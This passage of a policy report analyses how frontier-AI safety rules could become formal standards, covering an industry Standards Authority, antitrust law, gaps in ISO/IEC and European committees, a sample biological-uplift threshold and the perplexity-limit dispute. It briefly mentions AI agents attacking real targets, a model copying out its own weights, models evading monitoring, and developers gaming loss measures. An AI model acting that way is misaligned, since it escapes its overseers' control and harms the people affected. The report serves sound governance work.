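In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them.

His complaint is stronger against the Standards Authority than against Appia, which has a wide range of members and publishes its specifications for anyone to use. OpenAI has no vote in SC 42, but in the authority it would be one of three companies that choose the rules, the auditors' qualifications and the definition of a frontier model. A testing requirement that costs each developer $50 million a year would be a minor expense for Google but could put a smaller rival out of business.

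The plan to initially exclude Meta and open-model developers is partial evidence against the cartel theory, because the rules would at first burden mainly the founders. But the excluded companies would later have to meet rules they had no part in writing. The exclusion also limits how much the authority can improve safety, because a non-member could release a dangerous open model untested.

Supporters emphasise speed and expertise. Hassabis first hoped to have the organisation running within six months, whereas an ISO project may take 36 months to reach approval. But speed alone is a weak argument for industry control, because work on the EU's Code of Practice and testing at AISI have also progressed quickly without industry in charge. An organisation that is set up quickly may also still be slow to agree on a difficult threshold.

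The argument from expertise is better. The developers have the unreleased models, the staff who understand them and the computing power to test them at scale. Hassabis wants substantial industry funding so that the new body can hire people of the same quality. A well-funded tester with guaranteed early access would improve on AISI, whose access is less secure. Industry could fund the body without controlling its rules, as is partly the case at FINRA, where the SEC has the final say.

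### The antitrust question

On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Several executives can share an opinion without making an agreement, so the public statements are fairly weak evidence by themselves. But three of the defendants were already discussing a standards body before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The subscribers could argue that those talks gave the defendants an opportunity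 to agree.

Safety is not a complete defence to a claim under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1988 the court allowed a claim against a maker of steel conduit that had helped pack a standards meeting with 230 new members to keep plastic conduit out of the US electrical code. The second case suggests a legal risk for any standards body whose dominant members exclude a rival's product.

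FINRA has some protection from antitrust law because Congress authorised its work and the SEC supervises it. Courts have held that securities law can displace antitrust law where the two conflict, but the protection depends on supervision. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for cutting off a broker's telephone connections to the exchange's members without a hearing. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision.

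The legal risk therefore depends on what the Standards Authority does. Common forms for reporting incidents should be fairly safe. Accrediting auditors is riskier if the authority turns qualified ones away. Hassabis's proposed slowdown, a coordinated delay of new models, is the measure most relevant to catastrophic risk, but it is also the hardest for a private body to carry out lawfully, because competitors would be agreeing to withhold products from customers.

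Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A 2004 law offers more lenient antitrust treatment to standards organisations that have open procedures, balance interests, allow appeals and work by consensus. It protects the organisation but not the companies that take part. To qualify, the Standards Authority would have to give Cohere, Meta and others a real say. This would also answer much of Gomez's complaint, but it would probably make the authority slower.

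## Why frontier-risk content developed outside the formal bodies

ISO and IEC already have the open procedures that a private standards authority would need to adopt, but the detailed material on frontier risk is in company policies, the EU's Code of Practice and guidance from government institutes. The material may have moved there because the formal bodies could not agree on it, in which case a proposal to turn developer frameworks into formal standards would probably meet the same opposition. If nobody ever asked the formal bodies to take it up, such a proposal might pass fairly easily.

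### Whether the material ever moved

No published formal standard is known to have contained frontier-risk material, so it appears to have started elsewhere. Anthropic released the first developer framework in September 2023. The earliest SC 42 document known to name CBRN weapons, China's proposal on generative AI, came seven months later. The Code's capability tiers then came largely from company frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum asked NIST to bring frontier testing to SC 42. Most of the movement has therefore been towards official and formal texts, and the question is why so little of the material has reached them.

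The one possible exception is TS 25568, which grew out of China's proposal. Its 2024 outline covered CBRN information and "uncontrollable model autonomy", but SC 42 may have cut either subject since then.

### Signs of disagreement

Disagreement in a committee usually leaves evidence. Countries vote a proposal down, a working group deletes a passage after comments, or a national body records an objection. Since no single country has a veto, the evidence should show opposition from a sizeable bloc.

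In SC 42, the best public evidence points slightly the other way, because TS 25568 won its opening vote. It is less clear what has happened to its content. In November 2026, People's Daily's *我国已牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026) described the guide as a response to shared global risks such as deepfakes and model poisoning, and did not mention weapons or loss of control. This is very weak evidence that the committee removed the catastrophic risks, because a reporter with room for only one sentence might also have picked two familiar examples.

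A recorded disagreement in JTC 21 concerned quality management for high-risk systems rather than frontier risk. The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 partly because of its concept of risk. This dispute could return in a frontier standard, since it is partly about whether a developer must count harm to outsiders. About a dozen Commission officials had also reviewed all of JTC 21's draft harmonised standards in February 2025. The main problems they found were the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

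If national rivalries were the only obstacle in SC 42, developers could have taken their frameworks to IEEE, where companies can vote directly and countries have no vote. No IEEE proposal on frontier risk is publicly known to have failed, yet Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a new body. This suggests that they want more than to avoid national rivalries, such as speed or control.

The clearest reported disagreement over frontier standards was about the White House's draft executive order, which according to Stan stalled inside the administration. That failure to agree did push the work elsewhere, but out of government rather than out of a standards committee.

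### What outsiders can see

The lack of traces would be stronger evidence if outsiders could look for them properly, but a recent inquiry by the European Ombudsman shows that they can see little of JTC 21's work.

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which handles the standards on risk and quality management. The group complained to the Ombudsman in July, before the Commission had answered. In late August the Commission replied that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations.

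The Commission told the Ombudsman that JTC 21's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents inside the cooperating organisations. Participants who use information that is not in the official minutes also cannot identify one another without consent. If several delegations had opposed a passage on biological weapons, the public would probably never have heard about it.

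The evidence on who takes part is thin too. A questionnaire launched in March 2025 found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Corporate Europe Observatory says that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. Both could be true, because a company that pays someone to work on standards full time can have more influence than several volunteers. "Independents" could also include consultants with industry clients, and the complainant wants consultants to name those clients. The survey results are on the closed platform, so outsiders cannot check how many experts answered or how the survey classified them.

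Some groups without a commercial interest in AI take part in JTC 21's work. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all of its working groups, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. An organisation for small businesses runs Working Group 2. None of this shows whether any participants work for frontier developers, or what positions they took.

In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, reported that her inquiry found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before it approves them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

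The law does not clearly give outsiders access to drafts, minutes or lists of participants. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice had ruled only on finished harmonised standards, finding an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The court took no position on minutes or lists of participants. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

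SC 42 is only a little easier to follow. ISO publishes when a project starts and which stage it has reached, but not how each country voted or what text was cut between drafts.

Because the records are so closed, finding no trace of a disagreement is only weak evidence against the hypothesis that disagreement kept frontier risk out of formal standards. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose someone considers that hypothesis 50% likely and thinks such a disagreement would have had a 30% chance of becoming public. After finding no trace of one, that person should lower the estimate only to 41%.

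### What countries propose

Countries can only reject a standard that someone has proposed, so it helps to know what they propose. China's market regulator gave an unusually broad account at a press conference on 24 November 2026, announcing that the country leads work on 78 international AI standards.

Of the 78 standards covered in Wang (2026), *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*, 29 deal with foundational subjects, including data governance, human-machine interaction, and safety and trustworthiness. The other 49, or 63%, are for particular industries, such as manufacturing, logistics, water supply and city services. Sun Wei, an official at the regulator, presented the programme as a way to turn China's industrial practice into standards for the rest of the world.

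The gap may exist because catastrophic risk lacks a sponsor, even if few countries would vote against a standard covering it. A country gains from leading a standard where its companies already have products to sell, because the standard can spread their way of doing things. A limit on how much AI can help people make biological weapons opens no comparable market and would mainly restrict the proposing country's own developers.

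The list is only one government's account, and its totals show little about what the projects cover. The 29 foundational projects could include more on dangerous models than the announcement suggests, and People's Daily names the safety of large models among the key subjects. The list is still evidence against one version of the disagreement hypothesis, in which rivalry between China and the West keeps frontier risk out of SC 42. China proposed the project that came closest to the subject, and enough other countries supported it.

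### Other explanations

**The early projects began too soon to cover frontier risk.** IEEE began its fail-safe standard in 2017. SC 42 began TS 8200 in 2021 and finished its AI vocabulary four months before ChatGPT appeared. It would be unreasonable to expect those texts to discuss a chatbot that can help with a pathogen. Timing explains much less about later projects. SC 42 registered its amendment on generative AI a month after Anthropic published its framework, yet none of the terms it adds concerns harm.

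**Drafting is too slow.** SC 42 registered that amendment in the era of GPT-4, and by September 2026 AISI was publishing tests of GPT-6 Astra. A detailed test written for GPT-4 would have needed replacing before the committee could publish it. This is a good reason to leave specific tests out of a standard, but not to leave out everything else. A rule such as "the developer shall assess biological uplift before release" would be as usable today as in 2023.

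Slowness is also hard to separate from disagreement, because committees take longer when their members disagree. JTC 21's secretariat listed the time needed to reach consensus among the causes of its delays.

**The AI Act provided for a separate code of practice for general-purpose models.** For JTC 21, this explanation is the most convincing, because the rules for these models went into a code from the start. Delay and difficult negotiations did not push the high-risk material out of JTC 21. It missed two deadlines for its high-risk standards, and the Commission still left the work there. In February 2026 the Commission was considering guidance to fill the gaps, but it was not planning to write "common specifications", its legal substitute for harmonised standards.

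The Act cannot explain the gaps at SC 42 or IEEE, which do not work for the Commission, or the existence of the developer frameworks, which are older than the Act. Expected disagreement may still have contributed indirectly, if legislators chose a code because they thought a standards committee would struggle with the subject.

**The science is unsettled.** Ziosi and colleagues describe work on frontier risk management as spread across easily updated technical guidance, independent proposals, regional efforts and attempts to map what experts agree on. People tend to choose such formats when they expect to revise their conclusions. The lack of scientific consensus explains why no formal standard sets a limit on biological uplift. It does not explain why most formal standards don't mention the risk, because a committee can name a danger without knowing how to measure it.

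SC 42 could have required developers to define measurable tiers and let each developer decide where to set them. The Code does this, though its drafters had the same incomplete evidence.

**Most of the experts work outside the formal bodies.** AI companies and government institutes have the models, the test results and most of the people who have run the tests, which is why the first frameworks came from them. The Commission makes a similar argument when it opposes holding JTC 21 to the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's expert groups. It argues that such rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and JTC 21 would lose their technical knowledge.

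But a committee needs less inside knowledge to require an assessment than to set a threshold. The Berkeley group wrote its profile without running a frontier company. SC 42 also has access to some people with inside knowledge, since OpenAI takes part in its work and an engineer with an Alibaba address led the proposal on generative AI.

**Some details are dangerous to publish.** An attacker might learn something from a precise test of whether a model can help with a pathogen. This is a particular problem for harmonised standards, because the Court of Justice's ruling requires the Commission to disclose them once they are part of EU law. Their drafters could not rely on the document's price or a restricted distribution list to keep a test protocol from the public.

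The need for secrecy applies only to the most sensitive details, however. A standard could require a biological test while a government institute keeps the protocol confidential. Secrecy also does little to explain the gaps on loss of control, because many useful requirements in that area, such as keeping logs that an AI agent cannot alter, are safe to publish.

The gaps have different explanations. EU law is enough to explain JTC 21's omission, and early starts explain the gaps in most of SC 42's older texts. The best explanation for the missing thresholds is that the science is unsettled. The hardest omission to excuse is that SC 42's newer work sets no process requirements for named catastrophic risks. It seems more likely that few such requirements were proposed than that proposals were rejected out of public view, though the evidence for either is limited.

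### Political agreement in 2026

Governments came closer to a common position in the autumn of 2026, after the July incidents in which AI agents attacked real targets. On 21 September, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). According to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined by the launch. A day later, the Dutch government published the appeal with signatories from 21 countries and the European Commission.

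Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the signatories wanted mandatory testing before release, assessment by outside experts, and common standards coordinated between governments. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance, and bring governments together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

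The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by then. On 9 November, Britain, France and Japan signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), along with six other governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, which common technical standards would support, with a focus on cyber and CBRN misuse and on loss of control. At least 24 countries have signed one or both of the two texts.

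These signatures make it harder to argue that countries are fundamentally opposed to common standards on catastrophic risk. The United States, China and India, the three large countries that did not sign, would have at most three votes in SC 42. If 30 active members voted, that would be 10%, well short of the share needed to block a draft. But national standards bodies cast the votes, not national leaders, and some of the smaller signatories may not be active in SC 42.

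The agreement is also easier to reach than the one a committee would need, because leaders can endorse "agreed" thresholds without settling what they are. The September appeal and the Paris Declaration set no limit on how much a model may help with a weapon, and a draft standard that set one could still divide the same countries. Both texts date from late 2026, so they are poor evidence of what a committee could have agreed on in 2023.

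Neither initiative depends on the existing standards bodies. The Paris Declaration names the international network of AI institutes, but not ISO or IEC. The new body in the September appeal would have powers that ISO lacks, including the power to verify compliance. Company leaders expressed similar priorities at a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, where Sam Altman called for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and Dario Amodei called for systems that would let states evaluate frontier models (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Some frontier material may stay outside ISO because governments want enforcement, which a voluntary standard cannot provide by itself.

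### How to tell the explanations apart

More open records would help, but future projects will also produce evidence, because each explanation implies a different outcome when a committee takes up frontier risk.

| Explanation | What would favour it over disagreement |
|---|---|
| Early start | New proposals on frontier risk pass easily once somebody makes them |
| Slow drafting | The frontier passages survive every draft but appear late |
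| EU law | JTC 21 writes a frontier standard without unusual conflict after the Commission requests one |
| Unsettled science | National bodies object to the evidence, and drop their objections when other laboratories reproduce the results |
| Scarce expertise | A proposal wins the vote but fails because too few countries can supply experts |
| Secrecy | National bodies accept a requirement to test but oppose printing the protocol |

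These checks would all miss disagreement that keeps a proposal from being submitted. People who expect to lose a vote may never submit one, which leaves no ballot, comment or minute, and from outside this looks the same as a lack of interest. JTC 21's minutes would not help even if CEN and CENELEC published them. Only people who considered a proposal and dropped it could explain why.

TS 25568 should provide the earliest test, because readers can compare it with the 2024 outline once it is published. If the CBRN and autonomy passages are still there, the countries in SC 42 can agree at least to name catastrophic risks in guidance. If the passages are gone, only the national comments could show whether countries opposed the content or an editor wanted a shorter document.

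## Turning developer frameworks into consensus standards

Two formal projects on the safety of highly capable models became public in May and June 2026, one in SC 42 and the other in INCITS, the American committee for information technology standards. Neither appears to have released a draft by early December. To be useful, they will have to turn phrases such as "meaningful help" into requirements that an outsider can verify.

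### The American project

INCITS 594, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI", will apply to the most advanced general-purpose systems and cover every stage of risk management, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). ANSI gives cyber and biological threats as examples of the risks but does not mention loss of control. The drafters may still include it, since the chair of INCITS's AI committee, Rohit Israni, refers to "increasingly autonomous and capable systems".

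On 16 June ANSI invited industry, government, academia and civil society to take part. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) supports the project, and its director, Chris Meserole, was due to moderate a session on it in July, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the Berkeley centre that published the risk management profile described earlier. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) contains one argument for a separate standard, that tests under developers' frameworks often start from a far more detailed account of possible threats than tests of other AI do.

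The names of those who joined are not public. In 2024 the members of INCITS's AI committee included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, but also John Deere, Kaiser Permanente, Lockheed Martin, Visa and several government departments. The committee is also the American mirror committee for SC 42, so an American text on frontier AI would start with supporters in SC 42 who already knew it well.

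### The SC 42 study

SC 42's preliminary work item concerns the "safety of AI models, systems and applications". Its leader, James Gealy of SaferAI, also co-edits the European draft standard on risk management, according to Z/Yen. He therefore already works with a definition of risk based on harm to people. Little beyond the title is public. The mention of models is promising, since most of SC 42's texts concern whole systems or organisations. But the title does not limit the project to frontier AI, so the result could mostly cover other applications, such as hospital chatbots.

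Registering a preliminary item is easy. In April 2024, for example, SC 42 registered a study on auditing ISO/IEC 42001 by passing a resolution on a working group's recommendation. Registering Gealy's item shows that SC 42 is willing to have experts look at the subject, which is a much smaller step than agreeing on a text.

If Gealy's group made a proposal in early 2027 and the project then took the full 36 months, the final vote would come in 2030. A similar study, on AI reliability, had led to a proposal by October 2024, as Filip noted in *Opening Plenary Report* (2024). But he also listed two active projects that were moving to 36-month schedules, one from 24 months and the other from 18.

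### Routes to an international standard

An American standard or a company's framework could become an ISO/IEC document in several ways.

| Route | Starting text | Who has to agree | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New work proposal | An outline or a draft | Two-thirds of the P-members voting, with experts from at least five, then the usual later votes | Up to 36 months, or 48 with an extension |
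| JTC 1 fast track | An existing standard | National bodies, in an enquiry vote | Six months to a year |
| JTC 1 route for publicly available specifications | A specification from an outside organisation | JTC 1 approves the organisation, then national bodies vote on the text | Six months to a year after approval of the organisation |
| Workshop agreement | A draft by the workshop's participants | The participants | About a year |

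A new work proposal is the natural route for Gealy's study. The form that ISO/IEC uses in SC 42 has a box for turning a preliminary item into an active project, and NIST designed its Zero Drafts to accompany such proposals. Almost any subject can reach a ballot. For example, ISO/IEC's proposal *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models* (2025) combined testing, bias, ethics and risk management in a single project, and voting on it closed in December 2025.

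The fast track suits INCITS 594 better. Once the text is an American standard, ANSI could submit it to JTC 1, and it would go straight to the enquiry stage. Other countries would vote on a finished document that they had no part in writing. They could still demand changes in their comments, but at that stage it is harder to change a document's approach than to correct a clause.

The third route leads to a full International Standard, even though it shares its name with ISO's Publicly Available Specification, which is a lesser document. JTC 1 first decides whether to recognise the outside organisation, based on whether it is open enough and can maintain its text. JTC 1 recognised the Linux Foundation's Joint Development Foundation in 2020. The foundation submitted a specification on open source licences that May, and ISO/IEC published it in December. The Linux Foundation also hosts the Appia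 Foundation, so Appia could probably use this route too. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have to win recognition first, which might be difficult if three companies control it.

ISO publishes workshop agreements when participants in an open workshop reach consensus, and CEN and CENELEC have their own version. National bodies don't vote on the text, so these agreements carry less authority than full standards. Developers and institutes could use a workshop to agree on a common format for test results while a committee works on something more ambitious.

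The shortcuts save time on procedure. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) estimates that standards often take 18 to 36 months, and adds that the usual procedures struggle with value-laden subjects such as fairness. Deciding how much help with a biological weapon to tolerate from an AI model is at least as value-laden, and would remain so under a faster ballot.

### A biological threshold rewritten as a requirement

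Under the biological threshold in OpenAI's current framework, for example, a model reaches Tier 2 if, compared with the tools of 2021, it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The word "meaningful" would not satisfy ISO's rule that requirements must be verifiable. The table uses invented wording and numbers to show how a committee might rewrite the biological part.

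| Part | Possible wording | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Terms: novice | "A person with a degree in a life science and no experience of working with pathogens" | Consensus on which attackers to plan for |
| Terms: baseline | "The tools available to the public in 2021" | A practical way to recreate them |
| Test method: task | "The assessor shall assign novices at random to the model or the baseline, and set them a laboratory task with a harmless substitute organism." | Evidence that success with the substitute predicts success with a pathogen |
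| Test method: model | "The developer shall supply the model without refusals and with every tool it will have at release." | A way to show that the test drew out the model's full ability |
| Evidence | "The developer shall give the assessor all logs, and a trial plan dated before the trial." | Nothing fundamental |
| Decision rule | "The model has reached the threshold unless the trial shows, with 95% confidence, that it raises the share of novices who finish the task by less than 10 percentage points." | Consensus on the figure of 10 |
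| Consequence | "The developer shall not release a model that has reached the threshold without sufficient safeguards." | Science and consensus on "sufficient" |
| Exceptions | "No trial is necessary if the developer treats the model as having reached the threshold, or if it is no more capable than a model that passed." | An agreed measure of "no more capable" |

Suppose an assessor gives 100 novices the model and another 100 the baseline tools. Fourteen finish the task with the model and eight with the baseline tools, a difference of 6 percentage points. The standard error is about 4.4 points, so the upper limit at 95% confidence is 6 + 1.645 × 4.4, or about 13 points. The trial has not ruled out an increase of 10 points, so the model counts as having reached the threshold.

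With 400 novices in each group and the same success rates, the standard error would halve and the upper limit would fall to 9.6 points, so the model would pass. Under this rule, uncertainty counts against the developer, who can reduce it by paying for a larger trial, although few developers could put 800 novices through a laboratory before each release.

The result depends heavily on which side has to prove its case. If the rule had instead required the assessor to show that the model helps at all, the model would have passed with the same data and confidence level, because a 6-point difference is not statistically significant in a 200-person trial. OpenAI treats a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule that out, which is closer to the stricter rule. A committee could write that principle into a standard without settling the number.

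The 2021 baseline would be hard to reproduce. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so novices with ordinary internet access in 2026 are no longer using the tools of 2021. The assessor would need an archived set of pages and an old search index, and two assessors with different archives could get different results.

Another choice is what to count. The trials described earlier measured the average share of steps that novices completed. A group could average 60% without anybody finishing, for instance if everyone failed at the same late step. Counting finished tasks measures the danger more directly but discards information about near misses, which could become successes with the next model.

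Benchmarks would be cheaper than laboratory trials. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of developers' policies, singles out xAI and Magic for emphasizing numerical benchmarks. Benchmark thresholds are easier to turn into requirements, since an assessor only has to rerun the questions. But answering questions about a laboratory protocol is further from carrying it out than a laboratory trial is, so a benchmark requirement would be less informative.

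SC 42's closest work on test methods is Part 8 of ISO/IEC 42119. MLCommons, a contributor, says Part 8 covers red teaming, safety evaluation and what makes a benchmark useful. Members discussed the draft at SC 42's April 2026 meeting, which more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts attended (IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026)). A finished Part 8 could supply some of the rows on method and evidence, but it would help less with the 10-point figure or the word "sufficient".

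### How a limit could be derived

Ziosi and colleagues compare standards with developer frameworks and recommend combining the systematic approach of the standards with the specific content of the frameworks. The most developed proposal for doing so is in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos and colleagues, 2025). Stelling and colleagues later used its criteria to score companies.

In this approach, a developer first states its risk tolerance, which is the highest probability it will accept for a harm of a given size. It then models how the harm could happen and uses the model to derive two kinds of measurement. Key risk indicators measure danger, such as the result of the novice trial, and key control indicators measure protection, such as the share of dangerous requests that the filters stop. Whenever a risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must reach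 a matching target so that the remaining risk stays within the tolerance.

This simplified calculation uses invented figures. Ten people a year seriously try to use the model for a biological attack. The model adds 10 percentage points to each person's chance of finishing the laboratory work, and one in 1,000 of those who finish goes on to cause mass casualties. The added risk is 10 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 a year. If the tolerable risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, the safeguards must stop 99% of these attempts.

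That calculation defines "sufficient safeguards" numerically, which neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the developers' thresholds do. But the result depends heavily on the number of serious attempts per year, which nobody knows. The safeguards would need to stop only 90% of attempts if there were one a year, but 99.9% if there were a hundred.

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, raised a related objection in its comments on NIST AI 800-1. It argued that developers should not decide whether to deploy a model by comparing a risk estimate with a risk threshold, and that NIST should allow thresholds based on capabilities and adequate safeguards. The objection to risk estimates is sound, because a developer could get almost any result by adjusting the assumed number of attackers. But anyone who sets a capability threshold at 10 points also makes assumptions about attackers, without stating them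 in the document. A sensible clause would require the developer to disclose its risk model but still base the release decision on the two indicators, which an assessor can measure.

Campos and colleagues also want developers to do much of this work before the final training run, when changing course is easier. This part is ready for a standard now, because an auditor can check whether a developer recorded its thresholds, trial plan and planned safeguards before training began. In the earlier ISO/IEC 42001 example, the developer could still have chosen a lenient criterion, but a dated record would have stopped it from doing so after seeing the result.

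Gealy works at SaferAI, and several SaferAI staff worked on both this framework and the company scores. The framework is therefore a likely source for SC 42's study, though nothing public confirms that.

### The dispute over perplexity

Laboratory trials are slow, and each covers one danger. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a much simpler measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and use the results to inform shared safety standards.

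A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is e raised to that loss. Lower values of both mean better prediction. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

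He wants an "industry standard" with a first limit that developers would not cross until they had met a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes this passage and raises a basic measurement problem, which is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 175. If the first divides the text into 250 tokens and the second into 350, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50, so the second appears far more advanced.

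A standards committee could fix this fairly easily by dividing the total by the number of characters. It would also have to choose a common text that no model had been trained on, because OpenAI's published figures use its own code, which rivals do not have.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. According to his figures, as given in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

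Kaplan also objects that developers could change how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. He adds that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

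In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree that companies could game the measure, giving the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. They still think a limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development, and that it would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

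The two companies' positions are closer than the dispute suggests. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki himself listed his proposal's neglect of later training as one of its weaknesses, and he wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that monitoring and the share of development work done by AI deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

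Perplexity has an advantage over the compute thresholds in EU and Californian law, because it reflects better training methods as well as more hardware. It could not replace the biological trial, because a developer that removed dangerous biology from its training data might have a model with the same overall perplexity as a rival's but much less ability to help with a biological weapon.

A standard for calculating and reporting loss looks achievable within a year or two, since the leading developers already publish figures and disagree mostly about how to use them. A standard that sets a limit looks harder to agree on. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders endorsed the idea on 30 November without specifying the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

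### What could become a standard soon

The parts of a developer framework differ a great deal in how ready they are.

| Subject | Material a committee could use | Main obstacle | Ready soon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Definitions in the Code of Practice | Choosing between similar wordings | Yes |
| Process | The Berkeley profile, NIST AI 800-1, Campos and colleagues | Turning recommendations into requirements | Yes |
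| Test reports | ISO/IEC 42119-8, evaluation guidance from government institutes | Deciding what to keep secret | Yes |
| Incident formats | The Code's reporting rules, industry proposals | Different legal definitions | Yes |
| Capability thresholds | Developers' written tiers | Weak evidence linking tests to real harm | No |
| Acceptable risk | Limits from nuclear power and aviation | A political choice that few governments have made | No |
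| Sufficiency of safeguards | Red-team results, control indicators | Attackers adapt, and nobody knows how many there are | No |

A common format for incident reports may be the best place to begin. If a model copies out its own weights and nobody is hurt, the Code of Practice gives the developer five days to report it, while Californian law may not require a report at all. A standard could specify one form for recording which model was involved, what access it had, what it did, and when somebody noticed. The legal difference would remain, but each authority could apply its own law to the same record. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) treats information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as separate activities, and argues that the mechanisms need to be precisely scoped. This is reasonable, but a narrow scope also suits companies that would prefer to report less, so a standards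 committee should hear from the authorities that receive the reports.

Standards for secure development could follow. In September Britain's prime minister promised at the UN that the country would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. In October the AI Security Institute linked its work on best practice to that promise.

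### Weak practice and powerful participants

A consensus standard could make poor practice permanent. In the December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues, the median company scored far lower than it would have if it had copied the best existing practice on every criterion. "Codifying industry practice" could mean requiring either the median or the best. Most participants will find it easier to accept what they already do, so a committee that seeks only agreement may end up nearer the median.

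ISO reviews its International Standards at least every five years, so a weak clause could survive several generations of models. It could also protect the companies that follow it, because a large developer in California must explain how it incorporates international standards and could cite an undemanding frontier standard. A standard limited to a fixed list of risks, such as biology and cyberattacks, might neglect new ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) stresses that frameworks must prepare for risks that have not yet emerged.

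In their report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that policymakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early, but leave society exposed if they wait. Reporting standards are a good way to start because they produce evidence for later decisions. A committee can also publish its first text as a Technical Specification, which comes up for review after three years and does not imply that the subject is settled.

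Even a modest standard would have an advantage over a company policy because the company could not rewrite it alone. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its unilateral commitment to pause without needing anyone else's agreement. If that commitment had been a clause in a standard, Anthropic could still have stopped following it, but the clause would have stayed in force for everyone else, and Anthropic would have lost the right to claim conformity. Customers and insurers can act on a lost certificate more easily than on a revised policy.

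Large developers will strongly influence the text in any committee, because they know the most and can pay people to attend every meeting. The Forum that supports INCITS 594 represents the companies whose frameworks the project would draw on. Contributors' own work does get into standards. For instance, MLCommons reports that ISO/IEC 42119-3 cites its benchmarks as examples. That can be proper, since the contributors may have the best tests, but it also gives them an advantage.

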